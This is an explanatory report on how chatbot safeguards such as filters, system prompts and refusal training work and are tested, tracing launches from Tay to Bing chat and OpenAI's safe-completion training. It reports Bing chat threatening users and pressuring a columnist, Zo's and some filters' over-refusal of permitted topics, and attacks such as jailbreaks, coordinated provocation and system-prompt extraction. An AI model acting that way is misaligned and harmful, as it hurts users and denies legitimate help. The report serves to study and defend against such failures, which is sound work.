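# Filters and refusals in open-ended chatbots at release: how they work, how they are tested, and whether they suffice

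## What safeguards surround a chatbot when it is released?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Older chatbots work much like a telephone menu. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) describes how they match a user's question to a predetermined answer and lead the user along fixed paths through approved text. An open-ended chatbot has no fixed task. The user can raise any subject, and a large language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words come next) composes a new reply each time. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples.

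How much a developer can check before release depends on whether users pick from a menu or type freely. A menu bot that offers five choices at each of four steps has 5⁴ = 625 possible paths, and one employee could read them all. With free text, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to read. Each reply also depends on the conversation so far. It usually depends partly on chance as well, so the same message can produce different replies on different tries.

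A person cannot approve each reply before it goes out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites chat applications with millions of users as a case where decisions happen too quickly for human oversight. Mistakes therefore reach the public. In February 2024, Air Canada had to refund a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed.

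Developers test a model on a sample of conversations, train it to decline some requests, and place automatic checks around it. Each safeguard has gaps, so developers layer them, an approach known as defence in depth. Stanley and Lettie use a comparison from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

A second safeguard helps only if it catches harmful requests that the first one misses. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If they miss the same requests, 10% get past both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, describes one attempt to reduce this overlap. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's own responses separately from the surrounding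 filters so that their errors are less correlated.

### One message, layer by layer

A carer, a nursing student and someone thinking of suicide might all ask a chatbot, in the same words, how many sleeping tablets are too many. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time.

The safeguards start with the account, before the user types anything. OpenAI estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours at which its owner is active and the general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that the company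 defaults to the safer version when it is unsure. Some adults will therefore get the teenage version, but they can prove their age with a selfie or, depending on the country, an identity document. OpenAI also gives vetted biologists and security researchers some answers that it withholds from the general public. Because age prediction relies on patterns of use over time, it may indicate that an account's owner is probably a teenager, but not why that person is asking a particular question about medication.

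The next safeguard is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. It might tell the model to offer a crisis line whenever suicide comes up. The developer writes it in advance for all users, so it contains nothing about a particular user unless software adds something. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes such additions, in which the system inserts further instructions to steer the reply if an automatic check detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. A system prompt is only text, and it works because training has made the model likely to follow it. When users tried to override higher-ranking instructions in OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra followed those instructions 99.99% of the time. That is a strong result, but following the instructions doesn't help in a case they don't cover.

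The message then goes through an input filter. A filter, or safety classifier, is a separate automatic check that scores text for harm and can block or replace it; an input filter scores what the user has sent. For example, OpenAI checks all text and images going into ChatGPT's image generator and blocks generation if any of them violates its policy, then checks the finished picture before the user gets it. Because an input filter runs before the model replies, it can detect that the tablet question concerns overdose, but not whether the model will answer well. If it blocks every mention of overdose, the carer and the student get no answer.

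The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to recognise some requests as ones it should not fulfil. In a refusal, the model itself declines all or part of a request. A safe completion gives as much help as the safety policy allows, such as general advice on medicine safety along with a question about how the user is feeling. Unlike a filter that reads one message at a time, the model works from the whole conversation, so it can connect the tablet question with a remark about hopelessness twenty messages earlier. OpenAI tests this ability with conversations on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the intent. The model normally cannot see what happened in other conversations, although OpenAI now has a system that can supply it with safety signals from them.

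Training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The model can still produce what it has learned to decline, and some inputs, known as jailbreaks, get it to do so. Developers keep patching these weaknesses, which can cause over-refusal, where the model turns down requests it should have answered, such as ordinary medical questions.

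An output filter checks the reply itself. It can run while the model is still writing and cut the reply off partway. An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it, while a probe is a small classifier that takes little compute and reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. When a filter flags a reply, the system may block it, replace it, or hand the request to a less capable model, which developers call a fallback. An output filter is useful because it judges what the user would actually receive. But a reply to the tablet question that states a maximum dose may be right for the nursing student and dangerous for the person in distress, and a filter that scores only the reply would give it the same score in both cases.

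The last layer operates after the conversation. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses each account's summaries to find conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda campaign. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who may restrict or ban them. This layer draws on far more material than any other, but it acts too late to block the replies it examines. It also reduces privacy, because the developer must keep and examine conversations that users may have thought private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research and that some misuse remains hard to detect.

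### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many filters return a score, such as a number from 0 to 1, rather than a yes or no. The developer chooses a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores at or above it. Harmless text that the filter flags is a false positive, and harmful text that it misses is a false negative. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the filter catches.

An invented example shows how reducing one kind of error increases the other. A developer runs the same filter at three different thresholds on 10,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful.

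| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed (false negatives) | Harmless messages flagged (false positives) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 500 | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 40 more harmful messages but also flags 490 more harmless ones. At 0.5 the filter flags only 5% of the harmless messages, but because harmful messages are rare, 500 of the 590 messages it flags are harmless, about 85%. In real traffic, harmful messages are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, so an even larger share of the flagged messages would be harmless.

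The right threshold for a filter depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A developer who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon may accept many false alarms, which affect users with ordinary questions. For example, the biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent everyday queries about symptoms and laboratory results to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

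Outside measurements show the same tension. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two of OpenAI's models with their safeguards on, using one set of requests that a system ought to refuse and another of benign ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9%. The share of benign requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. Misses therefore roughly halved, from 33.8% to 17.1%, while false alarms rose almost fivefold, from 1% to 4.7%. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of stricter safeguards.

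Changing a filter's threshold trades safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, but better safeguards can improve both. On OpenAI's own broader tests, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on both measures.

Adding layers of safeguards lets fewer harmful messages through, at least when the layers' errors are unrelated, but it also blocks more harmless ones. If two layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless messages, together they can block nearly 4%.

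### Why long conversations are harder

Error rates for single replies look reassuring because they are small. A conversation contains many replies. Suppose that each one goes wrong with probability p, regardless of what came before. A single reply is then fine with probability 1 − p, and n replies are all fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the conversation contains at least one failure is therefore

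1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, a conversation of 10 replies has about a 1% chance of containing a failure. The chance rises to about 9.5% for 100 replies and 63% for 1,000, which a devoted user could reach within weeks. To keep it below 1% for 100 replies, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per reply.

To test resistance to deliberate attack, OpenAI similarly gives an automated attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. A model that does well on one attempt can score much worse when n is large.

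Real failures are not independent, however, and may cluster. If the average rate is 0.1% per reply but all the failures fall in a few conversations that go wrong from start to finish, only 0.1% of hundred-reply conversations contain any failure. No pattern of clustering can push the figure above 10%, so the 9.5% from the formula is close to the worst case for a steady rate of 0.1%. But when failures cluster, a handful of people receive bad replies again and again, so the 9.5% figure is a poor guide to who gets hurt.

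The more serious problem is that the failure rate may rise during a conversation. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one mistake can make another more likely. Suppose a developer measures a failure rate of 0.1% on short exchanges, and the true rate is 0.1% for the first fifty replies and 1% for the next fifty. The chance of at least one failure in those hundred replies is then about 42%, if the replies are otherwise independent. A test made up of single questions would not detect this rise.

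### Three things that "safe" can mean

So far this report has used "harm" to mean several different things. Stanley and Lettie searched a public database of AI incidents, kept 52 cases in which a chatbot's words had led or could lead to a bad outcome, and sorted the risks into ten categories. Some of these, such as false information and leaks of confidential data, are largely matters of reliability and security. Most of the others fall under three aims that developers pursue with filters and refusals. A chatbot can achieve one of these aims while failing at another.

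One aim of the safeguards is to prevent any offensive or embarrassing output. Stanley and Lettie cite a Meta chatbot that named a Dutch politician when asked who is a terrorist. Such failures are comparatively easy for an output filter to target because any reader can recognise them. But a single bad reply is enough to do the damage, so the calculation for long conversations applies fully here.

Safeguards also aim to keep a chatbot from helping with serious crime. The Frontier Model Forum's overview is almost entirely about dangers on this scale: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. A single failure may matter less for these dangers. OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of its biological safeguards because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored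 help over many steps. This is plausible for a novice trying to make a weapon, but it does not apply to a frightened teenager, for whom a single reply could be decisive.

The third aim is to avoid harming the user. Stanley and Lettie's categories include bad advice, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and conversations that feed a user's violent or abusive fantasies. The harm may build up over weeks of replies that would each look friendly to an outside reader, and it depends heavily on who the user is. Refusal is also less dependable here than for the other two aims. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how its models should respond to people who mention self-harm, partly so that Claude would not simply refuse to engage. Flatly refusing the question about sleeping tablets would offend nobody and assist no crime, but it could leave a suicidal person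 without help.

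## What did earlier chatbot launches show about filtering?

Offensive language was the first problem to end a major chatbot launch. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the writing of a 19-year-old American girl and learned from the people who talked to it. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some racist or sexist, and Microsoft took it offline.

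Microsoft said after the launch that it had built filtering into Tay, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the chatbot. On some contentious subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, Tay gave safe stock answers. Microsoft also had experience with Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. By its own account, the company had overlooked the possibility of a coordinated attack by a subset of users on a particular weakness. Many of the worst tweets repeated users' own words. But when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it "was made up", so blocking repetition would not have been enough.

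Forty million peaceful conversations are weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond when people try to make it misbehave. Developers now commission deliberate attacks on their chatbots before release, a practice known as red-teaming. They have also become wary of letting a chatbot learn from the public during live conversations.

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, came out in December 2016 and avoided whole subjects. It would not engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when the user's remark was friendly or neutral, yet it would discuss Christianity. Muslims therefore could not talk to Zo about their religion as Christians could. An overall false positive rate would not show this difference, because it combines all users' messages.

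Avoiding subjects did not stop Zo from making offensive remarks either. In July 2017 it told a reporter, during an exchange about healthcare, that the Qur'an was violent. Critics described the blocked subjects a year later, so Microsoft may have tightened the restrictions after that exchange. Still, a check on the user's words cannot catch a subject that the chatbot brings up. Microsoft retired Zo in 2019. Developers have since moved from banning subjects towards filters that score what a message says about a subject, and towards models trained to discuss sensitive matters with care.

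### A measured comparison in 2020

Four years after Tay, researchers at Facebook measured how well several of these safeguards worked (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*). They started with BlenderBot, the company's own open-ended chatbot, which had learned largely from Reddit discussions that included insults.

Their main design used a classifier to label both the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply as safe or unsafe. If either was flagged, the user got a substitute reply. In one version, this was a stock apology for not knowing what to say, and in the other it changed the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 that the researchers considered safe. When a tester wrote about making fun of old people, for example, the system offered to talk about the singer Gary Numan. The substitute then became part of the conversation, so that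 BlenderBot could respond naturally to whatever the user wrote next.

A classifier depends heavily on the examples it learns from. The existing collections held about 150,000 online comments labelled for personal attacks and some 24,000 other examples, most of them written to fool an earlier classifier. None came from conversations with a chatbot, so Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat naturally with one while trying to provoke it into unsafe replies. The workers marked every reply in these 14-message conversations as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. This produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots had written a third of those.

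Provocation worked better as a conversation went on. In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, each further message multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply (the chance of an unsafe reply divided by the chance of a safe one) by about 1.15 (a coefficient of 0.14 on the log odds). At that rate, a chatbot with a 5% chance of an unsafe reply near the start would have a 22% chance twelve messages later. The researchers think that the workers were finding the weak points of the particular chatbot they were talking to. A chatbot that bases each reply on an increasingly ugly conversation could produce the same pattern.

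The team also tried to do without a separate filter, because a filter takes extra computing power and anyone who downloads an openly released model can leave the filter off. They ran the classifier over BlenderBot's training conversations, and wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. BlenderBot learned from these edited conversations to change the subject by itself. Replacing the replies was more complicated than deleting the flagged examples, but a chatbot trained without examples of insults does not learn how to answer an insult and may repeat it.

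In the main safety test, each system continued 180 provoked dialogues kept out of training, and three people judged each reply. Raters judged engagingness by comparing a conversation with the modified chatbot to one with plain BlenderBot and choosing which partner they would prefer for a long conversation. The researchers also counted how often each system changed the subject when nobody was provoking it.

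| System | Acceptable replies under provocation | Raters preferring it to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety trained into the model | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| The same classifier as a separate filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Filter also trained on provoked dialogues | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
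| Provoked-dialogue filter plus topic filter | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

The same classifier worked better as a separate filter than as a source of training examples. Adding the provoked dialogues to the filter's training data then reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold could not have done. Unsafe replies fell from 23 in 180 to 10, and changes of subject in ordinary chat fell from 2.6% to 0.3%.

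Most of this improvement came from training the classifier on examples of how people attack chatbots, and much less came from giving it the earlier conversation. Xu and colleagues scored their classifiers from 0 to 100 on a measure called F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. On the provoked dialogues, the best classifier without the new training data scored 61.5. With the new data, it scored 78.3 when given only the latest message and 80.8 when also given the earlier conversation.

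Avoiding sensitive topics, as Zo had done, was a poor safeguard on its own. The topic filter interrupted ordinary chat most often, and it was the only system in the table with a statistically significant loss of engagingness. Together with the best safety filter, it reduced unsafe replies from 10 to 6, a difference too small to rely on. Lists of forbidden words were even weaker, since BlenderBot could be offensive without using any of those words. In a separate automatic test on Reddit conversations, a classifier flagged 10.0% of BlenderBot's replies when no words were banned, 9.1% when the researchers banned every word on one list, and 7.9% when they used another list instead.

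The 94.4% probably overstates how well the winning filter works. Its training data and the test dialogues came from the same collection effort, and the test replayed provocations that people had aimed at other versions of the chatbot, so nobody could adapt to this filter's weaknesses. In friendly conversation, the filter changed the subject in only about 0.3% of replies, so the people rating engagingness hardly ever saw it at work. Their ratings suggest that it rarely interfered with the conversation, but are almost no evidence of how people feel when a chatbot responds to a serious remark by changing the subject. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States, and that they did not study how a chatbot should respond to someone who mentions self-harm.

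Current systems still check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, but refusals, partial answers and fallbacks have largely replaced random changes of subject.

### BlenderBot 3, August 2022

Meta, Facebook's parent company, released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot based on this research, on 5 August 2022. It was about 65 times the size of the model in the 2020 experiments and could search the internet. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta chose a separate filter over training the model itself to be safe because the company's own evaluations had found the filter safer and no less engaging. Meta trained the filter partly on the provoked dialogues from 2020, added a list of suspect keywords, and wrote fixed messages for medical subjects such as covid and for users who seemed to intend self-harm. When the filter flagged a message from either the user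 or the chatbot, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), adds that users had to be over 18, accept that the chatbot might make offensive statements, and agree not to provoke such statements deliberately.

Meta had also drawn a lesson from Tay, and did not let BlenderBot 3 learn while it talked. The company collected conversations and planned to retrain the model in batches, after removing material from people who were trying to corrupt it. Shuster and colleagues tested this approach with a set of users, half of whom were such "trolls". Ordinary training on the mixed data produced an error rate of 31%. Discarding data that looked untrustworthy, judged by each message and the user's whole record, lowered the rate to 12%. When all the users were well-meaning, the same filtering raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

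The filter on live replies did less well. *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022) reported that within days BlenderBot 3 had told CNN journalists that Donald Trump was still president. Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which the chatbot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich." That phrase contains no swear word or slur, so a keyword list is unlikely to catch it.

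Meta kept the demonstration running. It argued that public trials were important for making chatbots robust, and reported that, in feedback on 260,000 replies, users had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues) later reported that paid raters found 0.6% of replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and as many as 2.4% in adversarial ones, which about 30% of participants held. Weighting the two rates by those shares gives roughly 1.1%, ten times what users had flagged. The figures cover different sets of conversations, and paid raters may apply a stricter standard, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on user reports as a measure of how often a filter fails. Offended users may close the page without reporting the reply, and users who provoked an outrageous reply have little reason to complain about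 it.

Here too, small failure rates per reply add up over a conversation. The conversations Meta released averaged about 18 messages, roughly nine of them from the chatbot. If failures were independent, about 5% of ordinary conversations and 20% of adversarial ones would have contained at least one inappropriate reply.

To reduce such failures, Meta used the collected conversations for further training, making replies that people had judged good more likely and bad ones less likely. Raters judged 94.4% of replies from the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. "Good" here covers relevance and sense as well as safety, so the figures do not show how much of the gain was in safety. A developer today would normally combine training with filters from the start.

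### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI combined the two when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than four months after BlenderBot 3. Its trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI then trained the model to give the kind of reply they ranked highly (OpenAI, 2022). The model thus learned to turn down inappropriate requests in its own words. Such a refusal can address what the user asked, unlike a switch to a randomly chosen topic.

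The launch version also had a filter that warned users about or blocked certain kinds of unsafe content. OpenAI had designed this filter to help outside developers detect text that was sexual, hateful or violent, or that promoted self-harm. Its categories left out many of the dangers developers now worry about, such as help with biological weapons.

On launch day, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would sometimes comply with harmful instructions and that the company expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. Rewording a question could also change the answer, so a tester who tried only one wording might miss a failure. In discussing factual mistakes, OpenAI noted that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The announcement gave no failure rates to compare with the figures for BlenderBot 3.

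OpenAI asked the public to find problems that its own tests had missed. Users could report bad replies and the filter's mistakes, and the company offered up to $500 in credits for the best reports. Semafor reported that people inside and outside the company also monitored content. In later guidance, OpenAI describes a wider range of responses, which can include warning the user, blocking the reply, stopping people from sharing the conversation or, for egregious behaviour, banning the account. OpenAI now uses several specialised filters and account-level checks in place of the one general filter it used at launch.

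### Bing chat, February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine, which ran on a new OpenAI model, to users on a waiting list. The best-documented safeguard at launch is the system prompt, because a user extracted it the next day. Among other things, the prompt instructed the model to identify itself as Bing Search and to keep its internal codename, Sydney, secret.

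Over the following week, Bing chat produced threats against several users and accused a reporter of murder. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, it wrote that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. These replies were quite unlike Tay's, because most contained no slur and many would be hard to recognise as failures out of context. Filters for hateful or sexual language are poorly suited to catching replies such as the declaration of love to Roose.

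Microsoft blamed the length of the conversations. Sessions of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or drift from the intended tone, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing*. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* quotes the company as saying that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Microsoft added that its internal testing would not typically have found such long, intricate sessions, and that it had opened the preview to find them.

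That is a fair description of what a limited preview is for, but Microsoft had reason to look for the problem sooner. People had complained about an earlier test version on the company's own support forum. In one exchange, apparently from November 2022, the chatbot told a user that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft also knew that people might talk to a chatbot for hours. In 2016, one conversation with its chatbot Zo lasted 1,229 turns and nearly ten hours, a company record at the time.

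On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five turns, a turn being one question and one reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* justified the cap with usage data showing that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. On a service with a million conversations a day, even 1% would be 10,000 long conversations. Microsoft also rewrote the system prompt so that the model would end disagreements and decline to discuss its own sentience, and made the application end a session when a user asked about the chatbot's feelings. Those rules resembled Zo's banned subjects more than anything in ChatGPT's design.

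The cap's one strength was that it did not depend on recognising bad replies. If problems start at around 15 questions, a five-question limit ends the session before then. But the cap also cut off people who were using long sessions well, and many users called the product useless. It also could not prevent failures that need only a single turn. One user had asked Bing chat what it thought of him, and the answer included a threat.

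Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per session within days (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*), to ten by 8 March (Digital Trends, 2023), and later to 30. Developers now rely less on cutting conversations short and more on testing long ones before release, often with language models playing the users, but long conversations have continued to produce failures since 2025.

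## How is a model trained to refuse, and what should a refusal contain?

OpenAI used sample conversations and rankings of alternative replies to teach the first ChatGPT to decline requests. Developers still show a model examples and then grade its attempts, but they now write the rules down in more detail, and other models do much of the work human trainers used to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI did this for o1 and o3, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

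### From a written policy to a trained refusal

Training a model to refuse starts with a written policy. Each safety-related request belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, and each category has a specification that separates safe replies from unsafe ones.

Engineers next turn the policy into example conversations. They give a reasoning model a request, the relevant specification and an instruction to consult it, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the specification, judges the answers and helps remove unsafe ones. The engineers then remove the specification and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so that it learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

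In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to many requests, and a grading model scores them. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For o1 and o3, a reply scored well if it declined a forbidden request or answered a permitted one.

This kind of training makes a refusal more likely but cannot guarantee it, and it is usually most reliable for requests similar to those used in training.

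### Why a yes-or-no refusal fails on dual-use questions

Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning their answers have both legitimate and harmful applications. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a general answer to such a question may be safe while a detailed one could help an attacker. A model trained only to comply or refuse has no good way to give the general answer without the details.

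Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, wording the same request in two ways. The model answered one version in full, with calculated values and a list of components, and replied to the other with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." In its written reasoning, it treated the version it answered as a technical calculation and the one it refused as a request for help with an explosive device. A fireworks technician could therefore be refused, and an arsonist given a full answer, because of how they phrased the question.

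If the policy forbids all questions about virology, the model turns away students and doctors, but if it permits them, some answers will contain dangerous detail. Moving the line between permitted and forbidden requests reduces one of these errors but increases the other, as moving a filter's threshold does. To avoid this trade-off, the developer has to allow replies other than a full answer or a refusal.

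### Safe completions

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced an alternative that judges the reply more than the user's apparent intent. The example conversations now teach three kinds of response. The model answers harmless questions directly. If a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines politely, gives a short reason and suggests something else. In one training example, a user asks about paying for chewing gum but walking out of the shop with earbuds in a bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

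The larger change is in how OpenAI scores the model's own attempts. One grader gives each reply a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy and 0 a severe or definite violation. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s.

A reply can score highly for helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. This encourages the model to do more than apologise when it refuses.

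The fireworks question shows the effect. The replies below are based on those Yuan and colleagues report from o3 and GPT-5, but the scores are invented.

| Reply | What the user gets | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | One sentence of apology | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe completion | A reason for withholding the figures, pointers to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and an offer to draft a checklist for suppliers | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
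| Full compliance | Calculated electrical values and a list of parts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If OpenAI added the two scores instead of multiplying them, full compliance would score 1 and the flat refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor the refusal. Multiplying them gives a seriously unsafe reply a score of zero, however helpful it is.

Even when the two scores are multiplied, a reply with a minor policy violation can earn more than a fully compliant one if it is much more helpful. For example, a reply with a safety score of 0.8 and a helpfulness score of 1 would earn 0.8, more than the safe completion in the table. The formula allows this even though Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy. How often it happens depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline replies.

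OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old version, the model had to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it should refuse if its reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not targeted help with stealing a car. Explicit intent still matters, so if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

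Judging the reply works less well when, as with the question about sleeping tablets, the danger depends on who reads it.

Researchers also disagree about how far to move away from refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the boundary between answering and refusing where it is, but making refusals more explanatory and constructive. That would help the fireworks technician who gets a bare apology, but it would not correct a misplaced boundary.

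### How GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the new training by comparing GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, but those models also differ in design, training data and general ability. To isolate the effect of the safety training, they also built two smaller models that were otherwise alike, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and each model replied to each request four times.

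Automatic graders rated GPT-5's replies safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on the others, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. The researchers think this decline consisted mostly of less severe failures. A reward that allows minor violations could produce that pattern.

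Among safe replies to malicious requests, the controlled model's helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety advice scores 2. The increase confirms that the model had stopped giving flat refusals, but it is weak evidence that users found the new replies useful.

Human reviewers provide a better check. They compared pairs of replies to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour without knowing which model wrote each reply or seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people judged each comparison.

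| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the paired model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved greatly in both pairs. Safety improved less, especially in the controlled pair, so some of GPT-5's advantage over o3 probably comes from its greater capability. Reviewers still judged about one in ten of GPT-5's replies unsafe or borderline unsafe, although the test used only requests on risky subjects.

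The new models' unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to answer in general terms leaves out the most dangerous details even when it misjudges a request.

The results were more mixed for GPT-5's faster version, which answers without lengthy reasoning. OpenAI found that this version handled requests about illicit activity significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and credited safe completions for the improvement. But the new model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity. Safe completions may help less in those areas, because making a threat partial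 or general doesn't stop it from being a threat.

### How well trained judgment does alone

Tests of a finished product measure the model and its filters together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September, reports results with the production filters switched off. The tests use single messages and cover 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic measures the share of replies that do not assist the harm when requests are clearly harmful or against the rules, and counts refusals of legitimate requests on the same sensitive subjects.

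Anthropic ran both sets twice. The first run used the bare model, which other companies can build into their own products. The second added the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot.

| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai | Benign requests refused, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
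| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worst of the four on harmful requests and best on benign ones. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 typically failed by declining the explicit request and then supplying related practical detail. In one case, it would not give a dose for injection but described how to make an injection safer.

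That failure looks a lot like a safe completion. Both decline part of a request and offer related information, but they differ in how usable that information is. Drug workers sometimes deliberately give advice on safer injection, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this reply was a failure. Anthropic grades conservatively to see as many potential problems as possible, and it notes that many of the replies it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use. The 5.33% failure rate therefore includes replies that some experts would defend.

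### What the system prompt changed

Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests fell from 5.33% for the bare model to 0.47% on claude.ai. That moved it from last of the four models to nearly tied for first with Fable 5. Comparing bare models can therefore be a poor guide to which finished chatbot is safer.

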